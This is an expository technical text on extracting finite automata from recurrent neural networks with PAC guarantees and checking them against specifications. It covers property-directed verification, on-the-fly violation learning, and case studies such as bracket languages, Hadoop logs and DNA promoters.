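Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, gives a small example of a known network error that the bound allows the automaton to miss. An LSTM trained on the language a*, the words made only of a's, classified 99 of 100 test words correctly and wrongly accepted the other. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, L* returned the automaton for a* itself. At these settings the first equivalence test draws just 369 words. A check of this automaton against the specification "only a's" would pass, even though the network violates the specification on a word in the test set.

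In another of Zuurmond's experiments, the error was in the automaton. The language consisted of the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. One extracted automaton returned to its start state after a wrong digit instead of rejecting the word for good. Only about 0.2% of the test examples contained this pattern, well below the permitted 1%. Of 200 runs, 119 produced an automaton that matched the original language exactly. Lowering γ to 0.01 eliminated the error from all runs, a surprisingly large effect for 161 extra words per test.

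### When the network accepts few words

Fidelity is a weak measure when the network R rejects nearly every word. If R accepts a random word with probability r, an automaton that rejects all words has a fidelity of 1 − r. That automaton also satisfies every specification, since it accepts nothing that a specification could forbid.

The email addresses that Weiss and colleagues used are an extreme case. Their alphabet has 38 symbols, and an address has to end in .com, .net or .co followed by a dot and two letters. A random string has one of these endings with a probability of at most 1.2 in a million, and a valid address also needs an @ sign. If a network recognised exactly these addresses, an automaton that rejects everything would agree with it on more than 99.9998% of random strings. Weiss and colleagues got such an automaton when they applied k-means clustering, with up to 100 clusters,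 to their email LSTM. The automaton's fidelity was 50% on the training set, where half of the examples were valid addresses and the LSTM was always right.

Random equivalence tests fail here for the same reason. Weiss and colleagues ran a random sampler on the email LSTM for 400 seconds, and it found no counterexample beyond the valid address they had supplied at the start. Their own search of the network's state space found the counterexample "25.net" within seconds.

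Applied to the words R accepts, the previous section's inequality shows that the share of violations among them is at most ε/r, where r is the probability that R accepts a word. If the network accepts one word in a million, every word it accepts could be a violation even with a bound of ε = 0.0005. Users of a network that filters requests or approves transactions often want to know this share. It is therefore better to report fidelity separately for accepted and rejected words, and to sample enough of each.

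Accepted words are hard to find by chance, so the tester needs another way to produce them. Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three samplers within the same verification procedure, on 138 specifications for 30 networks. The procedure found a mistake for 94 specifications using random words and for 109 using accepted and rejected words drawn from the current hypothesis, which also took less than half the time. It found one for only 30 when it searched for words on which the network's output is close to 0.5, and the researchers suspect that the scoring function misdirected this search.

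Changing the sampler also changes what ε refers to. Words drawn from the hypothesis follow a distribution that shifts whenever L* revises the hypothesis, so a final bound holds at most for the last of these distributions. A guided search doesn't draw independent words, so the sample-size formula doesn't apply when the search finds nothing. These samplers are good for finding violations, but to get a guarantee as well, the tester should follow them with a separate random test on words from a distribution the user cares about.

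### When real inputs differ from test words

A PAC guarantee for one distribution carries over to another only under strong conditions. Suppose the network's error rate is at most ε under the test distribution. If no word is more than c times as probable in real use as in the test distribution, the error rate in use is at most cε. This follows from adding up the probabilities of the words on which the network errs.

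Often no such c exists. Suppose the tester draws words with p = 0.01, which gives an average length of 99, while the logs in real use average 999 symbols, which corresponds to p = 0.001. The ratio of a word's probability in use to its probability in the test then grows without limit as words get longer. A network that is wrong on all words of 1,000 or more symbols has an error rate of about 0.00004 in the test and 37% in use.

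Choosing the lengths more evenly helps. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) first draws a length uniformly from a fixed range and then draws a word of that length from the language. The paper says that, at a minimum, every word of the language within the range should have a chance of appearing. If the range went from 0 to 1,999 symbols and the language had words of every length, half of the sampled words would have 1,000 symbols or more, and an overall bound of 0.0005 would imply a bound of 0.001 for those words. Words longer than the range allows have probability zero, so the bound doesn't restrict what the network does on them. Uniform lengths also don't help with patterns that are rare at every length.

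Recent work still depends on a chosen distribution. In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extract automata that can store a few numbers from the input and compare later numbers with them, which suits data such as share prices. They can check exactly whether a small change to a sequence alters the automaton's answer. For the network, they describe the guarantee as "statistical rather than absolute" and relative to a reference distribution of inputs. They compare it to methods for explaining individual predictions, such as LIME and SHAP, which also rely on background samples or random changes to an input.

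The ε/q bound limits how far the stability result applies to the network. Sequences close to one price history make up a tiny part of any realistic distribution, so the automaton and the network can agree on nearly all random sequences, and the network may still change its answer near that history where the automaton does not. When a change to the history alters the automaton's answer, the result is easier to check, because Hong and colleagues run the network on the changed history to see whether its answer changes too.

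### When no finite automaton is right

If the network's language is not regular, every hypothesis automaton differs from the network on infinitely many words, so L* with exact equivalence queries would never stop. With sampled queries, it can still stop once the remaining differences are so improbable that the sample is unlikely to include one.

Take a network that recognises aⁿbⁿ perfectly, and draw words over {a, b} with equally likely letters and p = 0.01. The word aⁿbⁿ has probability 0.01 · 0.495²ⁿ, so each step from n to n + 1 makes it about four times less likely. Now consider a six-state automaton that accepts only the empty word, ab and aabb. It differs from the network on all words aⁿbⁿ with n ≥ 3, and these have a total probability of

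0.01 · 0.495⁶/(1 − 0.495²) ≈ 0.0002.

That is below 0.0005, so the automaton meets the bound with 99.98% fidelity, although it gets the language wrong from n = 3 onwards. If ε were a hundred times smaller, the automaton would need to learn only three or four more words.

Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on balanced brackets with one additional letter, using sequences of up to 20 symbols, and extracted automata with different values of ε. Every run ended with a successful equivalence test. At γ = 0.005, the final test had 1,899 words on average for ε = 0.005 and 203,007 for ε = 0.00005. Solving the sample-size formula for the number of hypotheses gives about six in the first case and seven in the second. Making ε a hundred times smaller therefore took about a hundred times as many test words and led to roughly one more revision of the automaton.

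Zuurmond tested how early such runs stop. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, L* ended after 31 equivalence queries on an LSTM for aⁿbⁿ and after 96 on one for palindromes. The last queries sampled 2,449 and 6,954 words, respectively, and found no disagreement. These runs went through many more hypotheses than the bracket runs, probably because Zuurmond's test words came from training data with a guaranteed share of accepted words, so long accepted words were less rare.

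The resulting automata mostly classified short words correctly but rejected most of the longer ones, including those that the network accepted. A check of L(R) ⊆ L(A) on such an automaton would therefore miss violations among the longer words that the automaton wrongly rejects. With the stricter parameters ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.01, L* did not finish within the five-minute limit. Zuurmond also varied the time limit for the palindromes. The word length at which accuracy began to fall rose slowly at first, but after about 50 seconds it stayed at around 11 letters, even though the number of queries kept growing.

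## What is gained by checking the property while the automaton is being learned?

Much of a full extraction is wasted if the aim is only to find out whether a network breaks one rule. L* revises its hypothesis until it matches the network on nearly all sampled words, including those irrelevant to the rule, and the model checker starts only after that. Peled and colleagues made this objection for ordinary systems in 1999 and proposed checking the property on every hypothesis during learning. Khmelnitsky and colleagues adapted the idea to recurrent networks between 2020 and 2022, calling it property-directed verification.

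### The procedure

The user supplies the network R, the specification A and the two parameters ε and γ. The program then works in a loop:

1. L* runs R on words until it has a hypothesis H.
2. A model checker tests, exactly, whether L(H) ⊆ L(A).
3. If the test fails, the checker returns a word that H accepts and A forbids, and the program runs R on it. If R accepts the word, the program reports a violation and stops. If R rejects it, L* uses the word to revise H, and the program goes back to step 2.
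4. If H complies, the program draws random words and looks for one that R accepts and H rejects. If it finds one, L* revises H and the program goes back to step 2. If it finds none, it reports "property satisfied" and stops.

That last verdict has the PAC guarantee derived in the previous section. In step 4, the program searches only for words that R accepts and H rejects. Words that H accepts and R rejects do no harm, because H has already passed the check against A. The program can therefore stop with an H that accepts far more than the network does, while a full extraction would have to remove those differences too.

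In the earlier file-log example, suppose the network counts opens only up to two and so wrongly accepts o o c r. L* runs the network on the empty word and on o, c and r, and the network rejects only r. Three more queries (ro, rc and rr) complete a two-state hypothesis that accepts exactly the logs without any reads. This hypothesis complies with the rule, but only because it never accepts a read. Sampling soon finds a word such as o r, which the network accepts, and L* adds a state. The second hypothesis happens to be identical to A, so it also complies. Sampling then finds o o c r, L* adds a fourth state, and the third hypothesis is the automaton that counts to two. This time the model checker returns o o c r, the network accepts it, and the program reports it.

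The program could have stopped one step earlier. The sampled word o o c r was already a real violation, but the published pseudocode compares sampled words only with H, not with A. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor that checks every word the learner runs on the system against the specification. In the paper's tests on ordinary software, the monitor reduced the number of queries by about 5%. It did not check the words drawn for testing, which is where the violation appeared in the file-log run.

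### Why small hypotheses are useful

A small H is quick to check, and the violations it yields are short, which makes them easier for a person to diagnose. A shortest path to a violation never visits a state of the product twice, so if H has n states and A has m, the violating word has at most n·m − 1 symbols. For a two-state H and the three-state file rule, the limit is five symbols.

A small H can also be wrong about most of the system and still lead to a violation, because the replay in step 3 filters out its mistakes. Pellen and colleagues compared the queries needed to find a violation with those needed to learn the complete model, using 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers in the original setting of black-box checking. For violated properties, checking every hypothesis took 3.4% as many queries on average. The reduction was greater for queries that test a hypothesis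 (1.9% as many) than for those that build one (27.2%). For one controller with 3,966 states, hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to expose all five violated properties.

These percentages cover only properties that the system violates. If the system satisfies the property, there is no violation to find early, and the learner has to continue until a test finds no disagreement. The systems were also finite machines, whereas a network may have no finite model.

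### Why a run may never end

Step 4 relies on sampling because no exact test of L(R) ⊆ L(A) exists for RNNs in general. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide for every RNN whether it accepts any word. That question is a special case of inclusion because, when A accepts nothing, L(R) ⊆ L(A) holds exactly when R accepts nothing. In the proof, the network's state vector holds the probabilities of being in each state of a probabilistic automaton, and each symbol updates them. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts some word with probability above one half. Like the earlier results on weighted RNNs, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

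Sampling ensures that each test ends, but the loop may not. Random testing can accept an H that rarely disagrees with the network, but if H accepts even one forbidden word, the model checker in step 2 returns such a word, however improbable it is. If the network rejects that word, L* has to revise H. These revisions could go on forever if the network's language is not regular. If it is regular, every counterexample adds at least one state, so the loop must end at the smallest exact DFA, but that DFA may be far too large to reach. Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge that termination isn't assured and impose a time limit. A run that reaches the limit produces neither a violation nor a guarantee.

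### The main experiment

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over a five-letter alphabet and, for each one, trained an LSTM on words labelled by that DFA. They kept a network only if its accuracy on the training set exceeded 95%. The networks were large for the task, with four layers and a hidden dimension of 600 for a 30-state DFA.

To make a specification, they took the DFA for the language a network was supposed to learn and turned some randomly chosen rejecting states into accepting ones. This gave 138 specifications, up to five per network. Each allows everything in the original language, and more. A perfectly trained network would satisfy all of its specifications, so every violation is a classification error.

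The experiments compared property-directed verification with two simpler methods. One tests the network directly against the specification on random words. The other extracts an automaton and only then checks it against the specification. All three methods ran with ε = γ = 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes per specification.

| Method | Average time | Specifications with a mistake found | Average length of the mistakes | Average queries to the network | Average states in the final automaton |
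| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling only | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 | none |
| Extraction, then checking | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 | 319 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 | 26 |

Extraction followed by checking did much worse than the other two methods. Its automata had 319 states on average, although none of the languages needed more than 30. L* was probably learning the network's errors along with the language, and those errors had no compact description. The property-directed method used less than 1% as many queries and found more than three times as many mistakes. The pseudocode for extraction followed by checking has no replay step, so some of the 30 mistakes found this way might be spurious.

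### Why sampling found more mistakes

Sampling alone found that 13 more specifications were violated than the property-directed method did. At least 122 of the 138 specifications were therefore violated, and the property-directed method missed at least 13 of them.

Most of these misses probably ended with the verdict "property satisfied". If the average of 21 seconds covers all 138 runs, they took about 2,900 seconds, so at most four of them can have used the full ten minutes, and at least nine violated specifications passed. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows violations with a probability below 0.0005.

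Sampling could find such rare violations because it drew 286,063 words on average, while a test at these settings needs only 15,202. The large sample also accounts for much of its running time. At the average speed of about 3,100 words per second, 15,202 words would take around five seconds, less than the property-directed method needed, but a sampler that stopped there would presumably have found fewer mistakes. So the running times, 92 seconds for sampling and 21 for the property-directed method, do not show that the property-directed method reaches the same guarantee faster. Its clearer advantage is that its counterexamples were ten times shorter than those from sampling.

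Random words were also well suited to testing these networks, because a network could misclassify almost 5% of its training words and still qualify, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues drew the test words in the same way as the training words. Random testing can do much worse when violations need a specific sequence of events. Pellen and colleagues compared black-box checking with a random tester that favoured inputs it had not yet tried. They gave this tester ten times as many test cases as black-box checking had needed queries. Black-box checking found all 27 violated properties every time, while the random tester found 19 of them at least once in 50 repetitions and only seven in every repetition.

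### What the guarantee refers to when the hypothesis supplies the words

The previous section compared three samplers for step 4 by the number of mistakes they found on these 138 specifications. They also differed in running time and in the number of queries, with a limit of five minutes per run:

| Source of the test words | Average time | Specifications with a mistake found | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
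| Random letters | 89 s | 94 | 14,647 |
| Current hypothesis H | 37.6 s | 109 | 12,857 |
| Search guided by the network's output | 176.6 s | 30 | 34,260 |

The hypothesis-based sampler plausibly has an advantage, but not a large one. In the main experiment, sampling random letters also found 109 mistakes, with twice the time limit and on a different machine. Computing time alone may therefore make as much difference as the better sampler did here.

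The search guided by the network's output starts from the empty word and extends words letter by letter. It prefers words w with a high score

f(w) = 1/|v(w) − 0.5|,

where v(w) is the network's output. An output of 0.51 gives a score of 100, while an output of 1 gives a score of 2, the lowest possible. The search therefore neglects the words that the network accepts with the greatest confidence, even though some of these may be its worst mistakes.

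When the words come from H, the guarantee can apply at most to words drawn from the final hypothesis, a distribution that is hard to interpret. Two runs on the same network can end with different hypotheses, and the same ε then refers to different sets of words. The sampler also mixes words that H accepts with words that H rejects, although only a rejected word can show that L(R) ⊆ L(H) is false. If half the sample comes from each group, a bound of 0.0005 on the whole sample allows an error rate of 0.001 among the rejected words.

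Khmelnitsky and colleagues also modified the sampler to make repeated words less likely. This is sensible when looking for mistakes, but the words are no longer independent draws, so a "property satisfied" verdict from this sampler does not have the stated guarantee. The 109 mistakes remain valid because the program confirmed each one on the network.

### Turning one counterexample into a family

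A list of misclassified words doesn't explain why the network fails. The hypothesis can help because its loops suggest how to extend one counterexample into an infinite family of candidate counterexamples, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a faulty flow.

In one run, the network wrongly accepted abcee. The letters abce form a loop in the hypothesis automaton, so the researchers ran the network on (abce)ⁿe for every n from 1 to 100. The network accepted all 100 words, although the specification forbids them.

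To automate this, their program builds the product of H and A and follows the counterexample through it. At each point it splits the counterexample w into the part already read, w₁, and the rest, w₂. For any loop ℓ that starts and ends at the current product state, it forms the words w₁ℓⁿw₂. Both automata are in the same state after the loop as before it, so H accepts all of these words and A forbids them all. The network may not accept them, so the program runs it on the words for n from 1 to 100 and declares a faulty flow if the network accepts more than 20. It found a faulty flow for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

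In the file-log example, the counterexample o o c r passes through a product state with a loop on o, where another o changes nothing. The resulting family o o oⁿ c r suggests that after several opens, a single close doesn't stop the network from accepting reads. The same state has a loop on r, which would also count as a faulty flow. But its family o o rⁿ c r only adds permitted reads before the close, so it doesn't help the user understand the error.

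The figure of 81 also lacks a baseline. With n = 100, the word (abce)ⁿe has 401 letters, and a network might misclassify long inputs whichever letters are repeated. A network that wrongly accepted most long words would meet the threshold with almost any loop. Repeating random sequences of the same length instead of the loops would show how much the automaton contributes.

### What a two-state automaton explains

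Besides certifying robustness to small changes in a word, Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried the method on networks trained with real contact data. The data came from seven records of meetings in places such as a hospital, a high school and a conference. A contact sequence is a chain of people along which an infection could have spread. For example, C D A B is valid if C met D, then D met A, and then A met B.

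For each record, they trained an LSTM to distinguish valid sequences from sequences with breaks. The valid ones had lengths between 5 and 15, and the networks reached an average accuracy of 99% on test data. The specification ignored the times and required only that any two consecutive people in the sequence had met at some point. A violation is a sequence that the network accepts although two consecutive people in it never met.

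All three methods found a violation in every network. The property-directed method and extraction followed by checking always found one of length 2, but the former used a hypothesis with two states and the latter used much larger automata.

| Record | Length of the mistake, sampling | Time, sampling | Time, property-directed | States, full extraction | Time, full extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
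| Kenyan households, across | 3 | 0.30 s | 0.22 s | 328 | 625 s |
| Kenyan households, within | 2 | 0.28 s | 0.27 s | 178 | 620 s |
| Workplace | 2 | 0.23 s | 0.77 s | 111 | 605 s |
| Workplace 2015 | 3 | 0.48 s | 1.11 s | 87 | 621 s |
| High school 2011 | 5 | 0.33 s | 0.19 s | 91 | 627 s |
| Hospital | 7 | 0.24 s | 0.006 s | 36 | 615 s |
| Conference | 71 | 1.51 s | 0.33 s | 38 | 876 s |

Full extraction took more than ten minutes each time to find what the other two methods found in about a second or less. The difference between those two is small. Khmelnitsky and colleagues emphasise that sampling produced longer counterexamples, with an average length of about 13, but one case, the conference record, accounts for most of that. The average for the other six cases is below 4.

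The two-state automaton explains very little. To follow a contact sequence, an automaton has to store the last person, which takes roughly one state per person. An automaton with two states can't do this, so it is a poor model of the task and almost certainly of the network too. It was useful only for finding a word to test, and any explanation has to come from the network's output on that word.

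Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude from the short counterexamples that the networks had missed some contacts or learned wrong ones. But the training sequences had at least five people, so a network might instead accept a false pair only because it is shorter than any sequence in training. Placing the same two people next to each other in an otherwise valid sequence of normal length would distinguish the two explanations. If the network still accepts, it has probably learned a contact that never happened.

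Finding mistakes of length 2 doesn't require an automaton. A record of 200 people has 40,000 ordered pairs, and running the network on all of them would find every false pair. The property-directed method stops at the first one it finds. The random-DFA networks provide a better case for the method, since there are nearly 49 million words of length 11 over five letters.

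## Can the violations be learned without modelling the whole network?

Property-directed verification can stop at the first violation, but until then L* learns a model of the network, including behaviour that the property does not restrict. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed learning an automaton for only the violations, the words that the network accepts and the property forbids. In 2021, Mayr and colleagues extended the method to comparing two networks and gave it a new error bound.

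### Learning the set of violations

L* builds an automaton E for the set of violations V. To answer a membership query about a word, the program runs the network R on it and checks separately whether the property allows it. The program answers "yes" only if R accepts the word and the property forbids it. For an equivalence query, the program draws random words and looks for one on which E's output differs from the membership answer.

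The program never builds an automaton for the network or the property, and it needs no model checker. Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that the method requires only a way to compute whether a given word satisfies the property. The property can therefore be a context-free grammar, a few lines of Python or a second network.

In the file-log example, the network counts opens up to two and wrongly accepts o o c r. L* first queries the empty word, o, c and r. All four answers are "no", because the network rejects r and the rule allows the other three. The first E has a single state and accepts nothing. Random testing then finds a violation, such as o o c r, and L* adds this word and its prefixes to its table of queries.

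If L* continues until E is exact, E has eight states, one for each reachable pair in the product of the network's automaton and the rule's. The network's automaton has only four, so in this case the violations are harder to learn than the network. If the network obeyed the rule, V would be empty and E would need only one state, however complicated the network was.

### Why a non-empty result proves a violation

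E has an accepting state only if L* queried a word that leads there and the answer was "yes". That word is a violation, because the network accepted it and the property forbids it. It remains proof of a violation even if E misclassifies most other words or the program runs out of time before finishing E.

Not every word that E accepts is a violation, because L* generalises from the words it has queried. The user should therefore run the network on any unqueried word that E accepts before reporting it as an error.

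If E accepts nothing and passes its test, this gives only the usual PAC guarantee that V has probability at most ε. This can happen only on the first test, because if an empty E fails, the counterexample is a violation and every later E has an accepting state for it. A completed run therefore yields either a proven violation or a single random sample containing no violations.

Mayr and colleagues point out that the program could stop at the first "yes", but they let it continue because the finished E describes the network's errors.

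### When L* has to stop early

L* may never finish if V is not regular, so the program uses Bounded-L*, which *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) introduced for extracting automata from networks. Bounded-L* limits the number of states and the length of the words that L* can query. If an automaton that has reached the state limit fails its test, Bounded-L* returns it anyway, with a word it misclassifies.

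Such an automaton has a weaker guarantee. Suppose k of the m words in a test show a disagreement, and the true disagreement rate is r. The probability of exactly k disagreements is at most

C(m, k) · (1 − r)^(m−k) ≤ C(m, k) · e^(−r(m−k)),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of m. A test without disagreements allows a failure probability of about e^(−εm). Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the new bound:

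ε̃ = (εm + ln C(m, k)) / (m − k).

Mayr and colleagues take the largest value of this expression over all rounds that the state limit permits, which comes from the first and smallest sample. With ε = γ = 0.01, that sample has 530 words, and the bound is 2.2% for one disagreement, 6.1% for five and 17.3% for twenty. The bound is quite loose because the derivation leaves out a factor of rᵏ. An exact binomial calculation for five disagreements gives less than 3%.

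In practice, the weaker bound can be far above the ε the tester chose. When Mayr and colleagues extracted whole automata from their cruise-controller network, the average bound was 7.3% with ε set to 1%, and 22.7% with ε set to 0.1%. They saw the same pattern with one of their bracket networks. This is likely because the larger samples needed for a smaller ε expose disagreements that smaller samples miss, so more runs continue until they reach a limit.

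The weaker bound matters less when Bounded-L* learns violations. If the final test finds disagreements, either E already contains a proven violation or the test has just found one. The verdict on the property is then certain, and the bound limits only how inaccurately E describes V.

### Rare violations

Until the program finds its first violation, every answer is "no", and L* has nothing to learn from. Apart from the few words L* queries at the start, the search is random sampling, so the chance of finding a violation is the same as without L*.

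Suppose every valid log in the file example must begin with a fixed 12-symbol header, and the rule also forbids a read directly after the header. The network has learned the header but accepts anything after it, so every violation begins with the same 13 symbols, the header followed by a read. With three equally likely letters and a stopping probability of 0.01, a random word begins this way with probability 0.33¹³, or about 0.00000055. At ε = γ = 0.0005, the first test draws 16,588 words and has about a 0.9% chance of finding a violation.

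A model of the network can help a great deal here. The user gives L* a valid log from the training data, containing only the header, as a counterexample to its first hypothesis. L* then queries the network on every prefix of the header followed by each symbol, including the full header followed by a read. The network accepts that word, so the next hypothesis does too, and the model checker returns it after several hundred queries. The valid log doesn't help the on-the-fly learner, because the log is not a violation and the learner just gets another "no".

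Violations are not always this hard to find. In the main experiment of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, random sampling alone found more mistakes than the property-directed method. Using a model to propose candidates is most useful when the network's correct behaviour leads towards the error, as the header does in this example.

### Running times in the case studies

Mayr and colleagues applied the method to six kinds of task and ran each setting five times. The table lists average times for several of the checks.

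| Check | ε and γ | Extraction of the whole network | First violation | Complete on-the-fly run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets, own grammar | 0.0005, 0.005 | 6.0 s | none found | 0.07 s |
| Cruise controller | 0.001, 0.01 | 135 s | none found | 0.08 s |
| Web shop, buying with an empty cart | 0.001, 0.01 | 7.9 s | 0.7 s | 103 s |
| Web shop, buying twice in a row | 0.001, 0.01 | 7.9 s | 37 s | 428 s |
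| Hadoop logs, forbidden messages | 0.001, 0.001 | – | 1.3 s | 456 s |
| Hadoop logs, repeated messages | 0.001, 0.001 | – | none found | 254 s |
| DNA promoters | 0.001, 0.001 | timeout | none found | 66 s |

When the method found no violation, it was much faster than extraction because the whole run was a single random test. Testing the network directly on random words would have saved the same time. When there were violations to learn, the method could be much slower. In the web shop, learning E took 4 to 54 times as long as extracting an automaton for the whole network, depending on the rule and the setting.

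### Brackets and a pair of networks

The first bracket network learned a language with one pair of brackets and one other letter, and classified all 50,000 validation words correctly. Every check against its own grammar ended with an empty E, and the strictest settings used up to about 240,000 random words. Mayr and colleagues also checked properties that a correct network has to violate, for instance that every accepted word consists of opening brackets followed by a larger number of closing ones. These checks tested the method rather than the network, and the method found violations in every run.

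Mayr and colleagues stress that their method accepts any context-free grammar as the property, although inclusion in such a grammar is undecidable in general. The grammars they tested are deterministic, so a program could also have decided inclusion for an extracted automaton.

The second network classified words with two kinds of brackets. Its validation accuracy was 99.646%, or about 177 errors in 50,000 words. At every setting, at least one run found a word that the network accepted but the grammar forbids. The validation errors were already a sign of this fault, although some may have been valid words that the network rejected.

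The verdict varied from run to run. With ε = 0.005, one run took 122 seconds and found a violation. The other four took about 0.03 seconds in total, so they almost certainly ended with an empty E and appear to have passed a network that violates its grammar. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows violations with a probability of up to 0.005.

When two networks are compared, V is the set of words that exactly one of them accepts. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on the fifth Tomita grammar, which contains the words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and another on a smaller language within it. Each network passed a check against the full grammar with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.0001, but comparing them produced a non-empty automaton of disagreements. Inspection showed that the second network rejected the empty word.

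L* queries the empty word first, so it found a difference before drawing any random words. The result shows that the method can handle a second network as the property, but it is little evidence of how well the method finds differences that are harder to reach.

### A cruise controller and a web shop

The extracted automata had produced only spurious counterexamples for the cruise controller. All on-the-fly runs on this network ended with an empty E, after samples of 669, 6,685 and 66,847 words for the three values of ε.

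Mayr and colleagues drew 2 million further words for each of those automata, but this check supports the verdict only in part, because it would not have counted a forbidden word that the network accepted and the automaton rejected.

For the web shop, Mayr and colleagues planted the faults by adding forbidden sequences to the training data and overfitting the network so that it would accept them. The network then classified all 16,000 test sequences correctly. The on-the-fly runs found violations of both rules, which forbid buying with an empty cart and clicking "buy" twice in a row. Finding the first empty-cart violation took about a tenth as long as an extraction, but finding the first double-click violation took longer than an extraction. One of the double-click runs ended after 0.002 seconds, about as quickly as a run on the cruise controller that found no violation, so it may have missed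 the fault.

The automaton for the first rule shows a pattern in the errors. One of its paths consists of opening a session, requesting the list of products and then buying with an empty cart. In this automaton, every request for the product list in an open session led to a violation. A developer could use such a pattern to look for the cause in the training data, which here contained the planted sequences.

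Such a description is less trustworthy when violations are rare. If V has probability v, E may miss up to a fraction ε/v of all violations. With ε = 0.01 and v = 0.005, an E that accepts one violation and nothing else would satisfy the bound. The tester should therefore set ε well below the violation rate, which can be estimated with the help of the first few samples.

### Forbidden messages in Hadoop logs

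The Hadoop study is the most convincing of the six, because the fault was neither planted nor visible in ordinary testing. The data came from the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores files across many machines and logs 29 types of message. An LSTM trained on about 4,900 normal logs predicts the probability of each message given the ones before it. The classifier multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole log, and accepts the log as normal if the result exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷.

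On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, the classifier accepted no abnormal log. The 2021 article reports an overall error of 2.65%, while the 2020 paper reports an accuracy of 98.35%. Under the first rule, the classifier must never accept a log containing a message type that is absent from normal training logs. The 2021 article lists 13 such types. Every run found logs for which the classifier breaks this rule, and the resulting automaton accepts logs with one of these message types in one of the first two positions.

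The threshold may explain the error. Suppose the network gives each ordinary message a probability of 0.6 and a forbidden one 0.0001. A log of 20 messages, one of them forbidden, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and the classifier rejects it. A log of two messages, one of them forbidden, has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and passes easily. If so, making the threshold depend on log length might remove the error.

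Violations were probably common among the random logs. At the loosest setting, the check of the second rule processed about 16 logs per second, and at that speed the first violation of the first rule came after roughly 90 queries. Random testing would have found it just as fast. L* added a description of where in the log the forbidden messages occur. It is unclear how much the fault matters in practice, since real abnormal logs may never look like the random ones.

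The second rule allowed an accepted log to contain message types 4 and 21 at most five times in total. All runs ended with an empty E, after 600 words at the looser setting and 8,295 at the stricter one. This network is a small language model. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) later applied automata learning to large language models, using probabilistic automata.

### TATA boxes in DNA

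A TATA box is a stretch of DNA that marks where the cell should start reading a gene. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise human promoter sequences that contain one, using 2,067 sequences with a TATA box and 14,388 without. The LSTM reached 100% accuracy on the training data, and there was no separate test set. The property was a short Python program that checks whether A and T together outnumber C and G at six fixed positions in a 50-letter sequence.

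Every attempt to extract an automaton for the whole network timed out, while the on-the-fly runs all ended with an empty E. The strictest setting, ε = γ = 0.0001, used 105,967 random sequences and took about 14 minutes.

Six random letters contain more A and T than C and G with probability 22/64, so about 69,500 of these sequences should have lacked a TATA box by the program's definition. The network accepted none of them. It probably did not pass by rejecting everything, because extraction with the same random sequences would then have finished at once with an automaton that accepts nothing.

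Mayr and colleagues conclude that the network is a "probably correct approximation of the property". Their check supports only half of this conclusion, because they searched only for sequences that the network wrongly accepts. A network that missed half of all TATA boxes would also have passed. To find such errors, the tester would have to run the method again with V defined as the sequences that satisfy the property but that the network rejects.

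## How do disagreements between automaton and network reveal adversarial inputs?

The checks described so far all need a property, and they miss any error that the property doesn't cover. A user without a property can look for words on which the extracted automaton and the network disagree. Since there are only two possible answers, either the automaton or the network must be wrong about each such word. Finding out which takes an independent standard, such as a known grammar, a specification or a person's label for the word.

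| Network | Automaton | Result of comparing them | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | agreement | nothing to correct |
| wrong | right | disagreement | the word is a misclassified input |
| right | wrong | disagreement | the automaton needs revising |
| wrong | wrong | agreement | the network's error stays hidden |

When an automaton and a network disagree, either can be wrong, even with the same network. In 2017, Wang and colleagues trained two small networks, with nine hidden neurons each, on the third and fourth Tomita grammars. Both networks classified every test word of up to 15 symbols correctly, while the automata extracted from them were right on only 93% and 98% of these words, so the automaton was wrong in every disagreement. On words of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer as the words got longer. The researchers think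 this is because most long words should be rejected, and even a flawed automaton rejects most of those.

"Adversarial input" has two meanings in this work. Weiss and colleagues use it for any word outside the training and test sets that the network misclassifies. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the narrower and more common meaning of a correctly classified input with a small change that alters the network's answer but not the true label.

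### Searching the network's state space

Weiss and colleagues look for disagreements by comparing L*'s current hypothesis H with a second automaton, whose states are regions of the network's state space. The search starts from the network's initial vector and the start state of H. It follows both automata symbol by symbol, shortest words first, and records which state of H corresponds to each region. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so no two states of H behave alike, and each region should correspond to only one of them.

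If the network and H classify a word differently during this search, the program gives that word to L* as a counterexample. A conflict also arises if two words u and v take the network to the same region but H to different states. There must then be a suffix s for which H accepts exactly one of the words us and vs. The program runs the network on both. If the network classifies either word differently from H, the program gives that word to L* as a counterexample. If the network agrees with H on both, the region contains two vectors that behave differently, so the program splits the region and starts the search again.

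For a network that accepts exactly (10)*, L*'s first hypothesis, H, is a two-state automaton that accepts only the empty word. The program starts with one region. The empty word and the word 0 both lead to that region but reach different states of H, and the network classifies both words as H does, so the program splits the region. If the vector that the network reaches after the word 1 then has its own region, the search goes on to 10, which the network accepts and H rejects. If that vector shares a region with the vector for 0, the search may extend only 0 from that region, never try 10, and wrongly accept H.

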